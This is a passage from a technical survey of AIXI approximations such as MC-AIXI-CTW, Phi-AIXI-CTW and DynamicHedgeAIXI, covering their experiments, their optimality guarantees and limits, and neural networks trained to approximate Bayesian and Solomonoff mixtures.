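In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the best possible average reward is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent's 0.06 is optimal up to rounding. The agent needed five million cycles to reach this score.

The agent scored 0.25 per round in rock–paper–scissors, which is the best possible average. The opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors when the opponent is playing at random and paper when it is about to repeat rock. Scissors averages zero against random play, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and each of those losses is followed by a certain win. In the long run, these certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds, which gives the average of 0.25.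 To find this strategy, a planner has to account for how a loss in one round can lead to a win in the next.

### Comparison with U-Tree and Active-LZ

Veness and colleagues compared their agent with two earlier ones that also learn from histories. McCallum's U-Tree (1996) sorts histories into states with a suffix tree and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ (Farias and colleagues, 2010) predicts with a method derived from Lempel–Ziv compression. Both agents store a value for each state or context and choose the action with the highest value, so they need much less computation per decision than a tree search.

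MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat Active-LZ and U-Tree on all eight problems in the table. Active-LZ kept improving but learned far more slowly. It has no result for tic-tac-toe because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle, and that game has too many. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests for splits took so long that it could complete only about 50,000 cycles in two days.

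The comparison with U-Tree is less certain than the one with Active-LZ. No reference implementation of U-Tree was public, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned its settings for each problem. They note that U-Tree's results depend strongly on these settings. For Active-LZ, they checked that their code reproduced the published results.

### How much the tree contributed

The planner in the last column of the table tries each possible first action many times, following it with random actions up to the horizon, and picks the one with the best average result. It builds no tree, but it used the same learned models and number of simulations as ρUCT.

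On most problems this made almost no difference. In Tiger, the average reward over 5,000 cycles of good play has a standard deviation of about 0.14 from chance alone, so the difference between 1.12 and 1.11 is not meaningful. Veness and colleagues concluded that learning an accurate model mattered more on their problems than planning several steps ahead. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the context trees work than that the tree search does.

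Extended Tiger is the clear exception, probably because of the random rollouts. In the original game, random actions after the first one lose about 30 points each on average, because two of the three possible actions open a door. This loss is the same whatever the first action was, so it doesn't affect the comparison between first actions, and the planner chooses the best immediate action, which is good enough in that game, as shown above.

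In Extended Tiger, the agent must stand up before it can open a door. Once it is standing, half of all random actions open one, for an average reward of −35. Standing up therefore looks like a mistake when it is judged by the random actions that follow, even if the agent is almost certain where the gold is. The score of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by sitting and listening forever. ρUCT can extend its search tree past standing up, find the door with the gold and run more simulations along that path.

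The tree helps less when the model spreads probability over many different percepts. The search can plan many steps ahead when a few percepts are much more likely than the rest. But if nearly every simulation produces a new percept, the simulations leave the tree after a step or two, and most of the estimate comes from random rollouts.

Better rollouts would also help. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a context-tree predictor on the actions that ρUCT chose, then used its predictions to choose rollout actions instead of choosing them at random. This clearly improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze, and they got similar results on the other problems they tried.

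MC-AIXI-CTW does poorly when it has little time to search. *A Model-Free Universal AI* compares it with AIQI-CTW, a model-free agent that also uses context trees, with limited computing power for the experiments. AIQI-CTW did better in every experiment.

### Pacman

Pacman was the hardest of the nine problems. The maze is 17 by 17 cells and has four ghosts, which chase Pacman for a while when he comes within five cells. The agent loses 1 point for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gains 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states, so planning would be difficult even if the agent knew the true rules.

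The agent learned not to run into walls, to find food with its limited senses and to run away from ghosts. Its score rose with more experience and with more simulations per decision. It did not learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. It looked only four moves ahead and remembered fewer than four cycles, so every direction in such a corridor may have seemed the same.

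The agent learned steadily in this version of Pacman, which is a large environment, but the experiment can't show how close it came to good play. No one knows the best possible score, and Veness and colleagues did not report Pacman results for U-Tree or Active-LZ.

### Two limitations

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. The first is the restricted model class, the suffix trees of limited depth described earlier.

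The second concerns exploration. In theory, a planner that searches with a mixture explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. But it counts only rewards that arrive before the horizon. AIXI can use the rest of its life as the horizon, while MC-AIXI-CTW looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead. That was far enough to account for the value of some information, such as the sounds in Tiger, but not the value of learning rules that would increase reward over thousands of later cycles.

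During the learning phase, the agent therefore also took random actions, with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$ in cycle $t$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ were set separately for each problem. In tic-tac-toe $\varepsilon$ was 0.9999 and $\gamma$ was 0.999999. With these settings, about 79% of the actions in the first 500,000 cycles are random, and the probability of a random action is still 61% by the end of those cycles. The agent therefore learned tic-tac-toe mostly from making random moves.

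The experiments therefore do not show whether a practical agent can explore well by planning alone. Random exploration was good enough for these problems, where the agent loses some reward after a mistake but can keep playing. Veness and colleagues expected harder problems to require a better method.

### Logical features in place of recent bits

Later work mostly addressed the first limitation. Several extensions of context trees appeared between 2012 and 2014. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng took up the idea of letting branches test any yes-or-no feature of the history. Their agent is called Φ-AIXI-CTW.

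The features are *predicates* written in a formal logic. For example, a predicate might be true of a history if more than 10% of the latest medical tests were positive. The truth values of all the chosen predicates form an *abstract state*. From the current abstract state and action, the agent predicts the next abstract state and the reward, rather than the full observation. It uses the same weighted average over trees as before.

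In MC-AIXI-CTW every history is new, so the agent can reuse only a small part of its search tree. Φ-AIXI-CTW maps many histories to the same abstract state, so it keeps its value estimates throughout its lifetime and needs far fewer simulations per decision.

The main test was controlling a simulated epidemic. The population is a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. At each step, the agent sees a positive test, a negative test or no result for each person. At two bits per person, one observation would take 2,266 bits, and a context of the last 96 bits would cover only 48 people's results.

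The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, vaccinate one of five groups, or quarantine between 20% and 100% of the population. It ranks people by how many of the network's shortest paths pass through them, so it can start with those who connect the others. The agent loses 1 point per person per step for quarantine and 0.5 for vaccination. In the main experiments, it also lost 10 points for each positive test and earned 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

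Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 candidate predicates, far too many to use at once, so they selected those that help to predict rewards. For each possible reward, their method identifies the states and actions for which that reward is especially likely, and drops any predicate that makes no difference to the result. It repeats this on 500 random subsets of eight predicates and selects the predicates that are kept in most of the subsets that include them. The cut-off can be lower for rare rewards, because ordinary selection methods tend to ignore features that predict them, but the epidemic experiments used 0.9 for all rewards.

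With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine at almost every step and ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger vaccine, it vaccinated most of the time and used quarantine only at certain moments. Its average reward was higher than with the weak vaccine, though it took longer to end the epidemic. U-Tree and PARSS, another method that splits states, had the same predicates but did not improve at all in the epidemic experiments. On four simpler problems, Φ-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both.

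These results depended heavily on the choice of predicates. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues selected them with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, the same agent learned nothing useful and its average reward fell. The agent's own selection was also imperfect. With the stronger vaccine, it kept paying to vaccinate people who had already reached maximum immunity. The predicates it chose mainly described the current infection rate, and even the full list had too little information to show when another dose would be useless, so every model in the mixture lacked that information, even though the mixture itself was exact.

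### Adding models while the agent runs

More data cannot correct an error that all the models share, so *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) lets a human operator add new models while the agent is running. They describe their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, as the richest direct approximation of AIXI at the time. A 2024 survey, *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this agent, its 2022 predecessor and MC-AIXI-CTW as its examples of AIXI approximations.

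Bayes' rule updates the weights of models already in the mixture, but it does not determine the starting weight of a model added later. A very low weight would delay the new model's influence, while a very high one would let it dominate the mixture before it has been tested. DynamicHedgeAIXI treats the new model as if it had made the same predictions as the mixture until it was added, so its starting weight is the probability that the mixture gave to all the rewards so far.

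Suppose two models began with equal weights, and the first has assigned the rewards so far a total probability of 0.06 and the second 0.02. The mixture has assigned them the average, 0.04, so a third model added now gets a weight of 0.04, which is a third of the new total of 0.12. If the third model assigns the next reward a probability of 0.9 and the others assign it 0.3, the third model's share rises to 60%.

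To limit computation, the agent drops an old model when it adds a new one. In the experiments, it replaced the model with the lowest weight every 4,000 steps. Yang-Zhao and colleagues compared the agent with HedgeAIXI, in which a new model inherits the weight of the model it replaces and so always starts with the lowest weight.

No human operator took part in these tests. The experimenters built each new model from lists of useful and useless predicates, starting with 5% useful predicates and raising that share by five percentage points with each replacement. In the epidemic and in a small taxi-driving problem, HedgeAIXI and DynamicHedgeAIXI both greatly outperformed U-Tree and PARSS, and DynamicHedgeAIXI improved sooner. In rock–paper–scissors, where two predicates are enough, DynamicHedgeAIXI's frequent weight changes made it less stable than U-Tree, though it eventually played optimally.

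The agent comes with a guarantee about its value estimates. Yang-Zhao and colleagues compare them with the estimates of the best sequence of supplied models, where the sequence can switch only to a model that has just arrived. The sum of the expected squared differences is at most

$$4kH^3r_{\max}^2\log N,$$

where $k$ is the number of switches, $H$ the horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $N$ the number of models supplied so far. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 models to 10,000 only doubles the bound. But the theorem assumes that the supplied models themselves generate the history. It does not limit the harm done when all of them are wrong about the real environment.

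DynamicHedgeAIXI also gives up part of AIXI's planning. The agent plans with tree search separately in each supplied model, as if that model were correct. It then averages the resulting values for each action, using the current weights. No plan takes into account that the agent may soon find out which of the supplied models is right.

In the two-lever example, starting with B is better by 0.5 in the model where B gives a reward of 1, because the agent would otherwise waste one pull on A. Starting with A is better by 0.5 in the model where B gives no reward. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the average advantage of A is $0.7\times0.5-0.3\times0.5=0.2$ at every horizon. An agent that combined the two models in this way would never try B, whereas full expectimax tries it when at least three pulls are left. In the experiments each supplied model was itself a mixture of trees, so planning could still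 account for the value of learning which tree within a mixture was right, but not which mixture was right.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues instead see the key limitation as their method's transfer of "a huge burden of learning to the human expert", who has to think of predicates that describe the environment well. To reduce this burden, they propose running the 2022 selection method on small batches of experience, and point to statistical methods that invent new predicates from data.

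## Which of AIXI's guarantees does a computable agent keep?

The guarantee for DynamicHedgeAIXI limits the error in the agent's value estimates. It does not ensure that the agent earns much reward, because an agent can learn the exact value of its own behaviour and still miss a better option. A computable agent can keep AIXI's guarantees about prediction if it faces a smaller class of environments, but most of the guarantees about reward fail even for AIXI.

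### Notions of optimality

Each definition below applies to a class of environments, such as all the computable ones. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ after history $h$, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and with more weight on earlier rewards. The highest value that any policy can reach from $h$ is $V^*_\mu(h)$, and the difference between the two is the policy's *shortfall*. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the notions are:

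- *Pareto optimality*: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one.
- *Prediction convergence*: the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities along the history it experiences.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality*: the shortfall, averaged over all cycles so far, goes to zero in every environment of the class.
- *Strong asymptotic optimality*: the shortfall itself goes to zero.
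- *Self-optimising*: the shortfall goes to zero on every possible history, even one that the policy would never produce.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced weak and strong asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends making them tends to zero.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every other policy is too, even one that always repeats the same action. If two policies choose different actions after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The first policy does better there, so the second cannot do at least as well in every environment.

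Prediction convergence is a more informative guarantee. It requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's mixture gives the true environment positive weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, under this condition, Bayesian predictions converge even when the future differs from the past. AIXI has a grain of truth in every computable environment. The condition is hard to meet when the environment contains other agents that are learning about the agent itself.

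AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But AIXI learns only about the parts of the environment it sees, and its prior determines what it tries.

### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy $\pi$, even a poor one, Leike and Hutter show how to choose a prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds another environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows the policy $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives $\nu$ the weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ the weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, these weights are 100/101 and 1/101.

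While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict every percept equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. Following $\pi$ has the value $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ in both. Any other action is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon.$$

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ stays above $\varepsilon$. It could learn that the threat is empty only by deviating from $\pi$, which it never does.

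For example, AIXI might earn a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, while $\pi$ gets one bit in three right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per bit on average, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random.

The new mixture is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. The change of prior can determine everything the agent does, yet it increases the bound on prediction error by only $\ln 101$, or about 4.6. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the bound rises from 693 to about 698.

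Leike and Hutter regard the universal Turing machines behind such priors as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI has the highest possible value averaged over all environments, but only when the average is weighted by AIXI's own prior.

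### Why asymptotic optimality is hard to reach

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start using what it knows before it has explored enough.

No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment with two levers, where A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B always gives 0. If the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.99, pulling B 29 times in a row lowers its value, measured at the first of those pulls, by more than 0.125. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some time $T$ it never pulls B 29 times in a row.

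We can now change the environment so that, after time $T$, the 29th consecutive pull of B gives a reward of 1, and so does every later pull of B. The agent receives the same percepts as before, so it acts as before and its value is at most 0.5. A policy that always pulled B would have a value of $0.99^{28}\approx0.75$, so the agent's shortfall never falls below 1/4. *A Model-Free Universal AI* states that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a final shortfall below 1/4.

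The proof relies on a fixed time after which the agent never pulls B many times in a row, and a randomised agent may have no such time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a randomised agent and proves that it is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 if its effective horizon stays bounded. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted weight. The agent usually follows the best policy for its mixture but sometimes goes on an expedition to gather information. The probability of exploring falls to zero as the expeditions become less informative.

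*Thompson sampling* is a simpler way to keep exploring. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the first two-lever example, where the model in which B always gives 1 has weight 0.3, the agent would try B after 30% of its draws. The chance that it has not tried B after ten draws is less than 3%. With the dogmatic prior above, it would draw one of the ordinary environments about once in 101 draws, so it would eventually deviate from $\pi$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, shows that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. AIQI and a related agent, Self-AIXI, have been proved to have a slightly weaker property, which allows a small permanent shortfall.

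A further obstacle is that no deterministic computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An environment can run the agent's program to predict its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent then earns 1 less than the best possible reward in every cycle. This argument applies to MC-AIXI-CTW with a pseudo-random number generator, and also to a neural network.

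Lattimore and Hutter do not consider this result a serious problem in practice, because the hostile environment has to be about as complex as the agent and most of the world is not adversarial. They see more danger when the environment is a learning agent. They doubt that access to true random numbers would help, but leave the question open. A computable agent can still have guarantees in a smaller class of environments.

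### Traps

An agent can also count as asymptotically optimal after falling into a trap where every reward is 0 forever. The shortfall compares the agent with the best policy *from its present history*, and inside the trap even the best policy has value 0, so the shortfall is 0. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable for agents that have to learn in environments with traps.

The exploration that the definitions require can lead an agent into such traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a "Try Everything" lemma, which assumes that the best achievable value in the true environment stays below the maximum. Under this assumption, if a kind of situation keeps recurring, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow any given computable policy for any given number of steps in that situation infinitely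 often.

The reason is similar to the one in the lever proof. If the agent stopped trying the policy after 50 attempts, its experience would be the same in an environment where the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever, and it would miss that reward. But the 51st attempt might equally destroy the agent. AIXI can avoid a dangerous action if its prior makes the risk look too high, though the same caution can prevent it from finding a better policy.

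*Regret* measures the effect of such mistakes as the difference in total reward between the agent and the best policy in hindsight. A good learner's regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the agent's lifetime, so the average loss per cycle goes to zero. No agent can ensure this when the environment contains traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that asymptotic optimality is enough for sublinear regret if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some minor conditions. Thompson sampling therefore achieves sublinear regret in such environments.

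### What MC-AIXI-CTW learns to predict

Veness and colleagues prove their results for environments that are *n-Markov* and *stationary*. In an n-Markov environment, the next percept depends only on the last $n$ cycles and the current action. If the environment is stationary, this dependence never changes. A deep enough prediction suffix tree can then represent each percept bit.

The fixed trees that describe the environment are not themselves in the agent's mixture, because the agent's trees keep adjusting the probabilities at their leaves. The bound on prediction error therefore has to include the cost of learning these probabilities. Suppose that the environment's tree for percept bit $j$ has $L_j$ leaves and a code of $\Gamma_j$ bits. Over $b$ cycles, where $b$ is at least as large as each $L_j$, the expected sum of squared prediction errors is at most

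$$B(b)=\sum_j\Big[\Gamma_j+L_j\Big(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{b}{L_j}+1\Big)\Big].$$

The first term comes from having to find the right tree, and the second from having to learn its probabilities. This bound grows with the logarithm of the agent's lifetime, whereas AIXI's is constant, but the average error per cycle still goes to zero.

Suppose an environment has nine percept bits, like the cheese maze, and each bit needs a tree with 20 leaves and a 39-bit code. The bound is then about 1,340 after 10,000 cycles and about 1,940 after a million, so a hundred times as much experience increases it by less than half.

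A second theorem turns this into a bound on value estimates. With maximum horizon $H$ and non-negative rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, the expected sum of squared errors in the value of any fixed policy, along the histories it produces, is at most

$$2H^3r_{\max}^2\,B(b).$$

This also grows with the logarithm of the lifetime, but the factor multiplying the logarithm can be large. In the example above, the cheese maze has a horizon of 8 and a largest encoded reward of 20, so the total reward is at most 160. After a million cycles, the bound allows a typical error of about 28 in that total. After 10,000 cycles, it allows an error of 234, more than the maximum total reward. Veness and colleagues' agent played the maze near-optimally after 2,500 cycles, so the theorem explains why it improves in the long run, but not why it learned so fast.

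The bound holds for every policy, including bad ones, so an agent may estimate its own policy's value accurately and still never discover a better one. The context-tree prior discourages exploration less than a dogmatic prior does. A tree that has no data for a context gives each percept bit a probability of 1/2. In the cheese maze, a reward drawn this way averages 5.5, compared with −1 for an ordinary move, so a tree that treats an untried action separately makes that action look attractive.

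Some of the test problems do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. In Tiger, all the sounds since the agent last opened a door, however many, are evidence about the tiger's position, but the agent's context covers fewer than nine cycles. The agent still performed well because a few sounds provide almost all the evidence it needs.

### When MC-AIXI-CTW is self-optimising

Veness and colleagues also argue that their agent is self-optimising, meaning that its average reward per cycle over its lifetime approaches the best possible average as the lifetime grows. They add a third condition, that the environment must be *ergodic*, which they define to mean that some policy makes every possible sequence of $n$ cycles recur infinitely often.

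The proof has three steps:

1. Treat the last $n$ cycles as a state. The environment becomes a finite *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next.
2. Hutter's earlier work shows that self-optimising policies exist for ergodic processes of this kind.
3. Another of his theorems says that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the best policy for a mixture over that class is too.

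The theorem requires a *countable* class, one whose members could appear in a numbered list. The context trees don't meet this condition because a KT estimator averages over every probability between 0 and 1, and these are uncountable. Veness and colleagues admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". They suggest replacing each estimator with a finely spaced set of fixed probabilities, which would make the class countable and should behave almost identically. They left the question of whether the theorem holds for continuous mixtures to later work.

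The theorem also describes a planner that searches exactly to the end of its life, which the agent in the experiments did not do.

Ergodicity excludes irreversible mistakes. Suppose the first action fixes all later rewards in two environments. In one, going left brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. No policy can do well in both, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after its choice has been made. Any class that contains both, such as the class of all computable environments, therefore has no self-optimising policy, and the third step of the proof, which requires one, does not apply.

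The test problems contained no such traps, so the agent could safely explore at random, but the same method could be disastrous for a robot near a staircase.

### How fast the search converges

The theorems so far assume exact planning. The search converges to the expectimax value if the exploration constant $C$ is suitable, as Kocsis and Szepesvári proved for UCT, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to 0. That value is the best achievable *in the model*, so more search does not correct a wrong model.

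This convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose that the search has tried an action $k$ times, and its scaled average is 0.5 below that of its rival. With $C=0.5$, and ignoring the rival's small bonus, the search tries the action again only when

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{k}}>0.5,\qquad\text{that is, when } T>e^{k},$$

where $T$ is the number of visits to the node. After 10 poor results, the next attempt comes after about 22,000 visits. After 20, it comes after about 485 million.

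This is efficient if the action really is bad. But a very good continuation may lie below it, and the search may need many visits to find it. If this happens at several levels of the tree, each level adds another exponential to the number of simulations. Coquelin and Munos identified this extremely slow worst case in 2007.

Later variants of UCT have finite-time bounds, which limit the error after a given number of simulations. One approach gives neglected actions a larger bonus. If the bonus grows with the fourth root of $T$ instead of the square root of $\log T$, the search in this example returns to the action after 20 poor results once the node has about 400 visits. However, it also spends more simulations on actions that really are bad.

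A theorem about unlimited simulations says little about decisions made with a few hundred or a few thousand, as in most of MC-AIXI-CTW's experiments.

### Guarantees for three kinds of agent

A trained neural agent usually has no explicit mixture with a known weight on the true environment, so the Bayesian error bounds do not apply to it directly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a result that applies to any learned model. If the model's predictions converge to the truth along the agent's own history, and the effective horizon is bounded, then its estimates of the policy's value converge too. The result does not show that training produces such a model.

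The table lists each property with the conditions it needs. "All environments" means all computable ones.

| Property | AIXI | MC-AIXI-CTW | Trained neural agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions converge | Yes, if the environment is computable | Yes, if the environment is stationary and n-Markov and the trees are deep enough | Only if training achieves it; the Bayesian bounds do not ensure it |
| Value estimates for its own policy converge | Yes, if the environment is computable | Yes, under the same conditions and with a fixed maximum horizon | Yes, if its predictions converge and its effective horizon is bounded |
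| Pareto optimal in all environments | Yes, like every policy | Yes, like every policy | Yes, like every policy |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal in all environments | No | No, if its random numbers come from a program | No, if it is deterministic |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal in all environments | No | No, if its random numbers come from a program | No, if it is deterministic |
| Self-optimising in a smaller class | Yes, if its mixture covers only a class where some policy is self-optimising | Argued but not fully proved; needs a stationary, ergodic, n-Markov environment and exact planning over its whole life | Not covered by these theorems |
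| Planning finds the best action in the model | Yes, by definition | Yes, with unlimited simulations and a suitable $C$ | Only if it uses a search with such a guarantee |

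## Can a neural network learn the universal mixture?

A trained network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture, even though it usually does not contain a list of models and update their weights by Bayes' rule. When a network with memory trains on sequences from many sources, the best predictions it can learn to make are those of the Bayesian mixture over these sources. In experiments with simple sources, where researchers can compute the exact mixture, the networks' predictions closely match it. The evidence is indirect for the universal mixture, which no one can compute.

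### The log-loss argument

Each training step picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the network to give that sequence a higher probability. The error is the *log-loss*, the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over the sequence, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The network receives the symbols but not the identity of the source.

If training picks source $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, the sequence $x$ turns up with probability $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, which is the mixture. The average log-loss of any predictor $\rho$ is then

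$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and it is the same for every predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the sequences with $\rho$ instead of $\xi$. It is never negative and is zero only if $\rho$ equals $\xi$, so the mixture has the lowest possible loss. The mixture weighs its sources by Bayes' rule, so a network that reaches this minimum must make the same predictions, whatever it computes internally.

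Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, credit the argument to a 2019 paper by Ortega and others. The procedure is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Training slowly changes the network's parameters, which then stay fixed while the network uses its memory to adapt to each new sequence. This adaptation is called *in-context learning*.

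Suppose that each training sequence comes from a coin whose chance of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of $k$ heads in a row is

$$\int_0^1\theta^k\,d\theta=\frac1{k+1}.$$

Out of a million sequences, about 250,000 begin with three heads, and about 200,000 of those continue with a fourth. If the network gives heads a probability of $q$ after three heads, its average loss on the next toss is $-0.8\log_2q-0.2\log_2(1-q)$. This is 1 bit at $q=0.5$, 1.34 bits at $q=0.99$, and a minimum of 0.72 bits at $q=0.8$. Training therefore pushes the output towards 4/5, the same probability Bayes' rule gives, although the network isn't programmed to apply the rule.

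After three ones, the KT estimator in the context trees predicts another one with probability 7/8, because its prior favours coins that nearly always land the same way. A network trained on flips of coins drawn from that prior would learn to output the same probability, so its training data acts as a prior.

The argument holds only if the network can represent the mixture and training finds the minimum. Neither is certain, so researchers have compared trained networks with exact solutions.

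### Comparisons with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted draws from a source with unknown parameters, such as a biased coin. In the other four, it was trained to maximise reward by choosing between two levers with random payouts. Every episode had new parameters and lasted 20 steps.

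The researchers trained ten networks per task and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimal agent's. The lever tasks require an agent to balance exploration against immediate reward, so the networks had learned when to explore without using a planner that looks ahead.

Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' memory. An optimal predictor for a coin needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers fitted one function to translate the network's internal states into those of the optimal predictor, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The first translation preserved the outputs well, but the second did not always, probably because the optimal predictor has a single state for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the network may have two, and no function can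 map one state to two. The network seems to keep the necessary counts along with irrelevant details about the order of the flips.

The similarity between internal states is weak evidence by itself, because the states of untrained networks often matched about as well. Even before training, a large recurrent network responds differently to almost every history. The agreement between outputs is more informative because it appeared only after training.

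A 2023 experiment that Genewein and colleagues review used a harder source, a coin whose bias changes at unannounced times. The exact algorithm has to weigh many ways of dividing the sequence into segments. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits). Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as does the exact algorithm for the first pattern.

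### From context trees to random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues extended these comparisons to prediction suffix trees, for which CTW is the exact predictor. They trained networks of five types and three sizes on sequences of 256 bits, each generated by a randomly chosen tree. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and the largest LSTMs (recurrent networks with a learned memory) matched CTW.

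A neural network can therefore learn the kind of mixture that MC-AIXI-CTW uses, but this takes a lot of training data. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, or about 16 billion bits, while CTW needs no training.

The same method could in principle work beyond context trees, because Solomonoff's prior $M$ is easy to sample even though it is incomputable. If a universal machine runs a program made of random bits, the probability that its output begins with $x$ is exactly $M(x)$. A network that reached the minimum loss on such outputs would predict like $M$.

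Some programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the programs' length, running time and output length. The resulting mixture is computable and approaches $M$ as the limits grow. Hutter had considered a similar restriction for AIXI. Computing the restricted mixture directly would mean running every allowed program. The network instead learns from a sample of programs during training, and then needs only one pass through its layers per prediction.

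Most uniformly random programs print nothing interesting, which makes training inefficient. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture stays universal if programs are instead drawn from any computable distribution that gives every finite program a positive probability, as long as that probability goes to zero as the program is extended. In their experiments, a better distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. But universality alone is a weak guarantee, because the dogmatic prior is also universal and can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

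The programs in the experiment used a language with seven instructions, ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The researchers could not compute the loss of Solomonoff's mixture, so they used an upper bound on it. To calculate the bound, they removed redundant instructions from the program behind each sequence and counted the bits needed to encode the rest. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, and the larger networks had the lowest.

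The bound is loose because it counts a single program, which may not be the shortest, while Solomonoff's mixture sums over every program that prints the sequence. The networks beat the bound, but the ideal predictor would too, perhaps by far more, so the experiment does not measure how close the networks came to the ideal.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helped networks with other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs benefited most on sequences from suffix trees. The networks had learned something that transferred to other tasks, but the researchers say they cannot guarantee that it resembles Solomonoff's universality.

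### Language models as compressors

Language models train on human text instead of the output of random programs, and no one can compute the exact mixture over the sources of that text. Researchers have used compression as an indirect test, since a lower log-loss means smaller compressed files.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 and Chinchilla, two families of language models trained on text, in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The models compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, images and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with figures that Genewein and colleagues reproduce.

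| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
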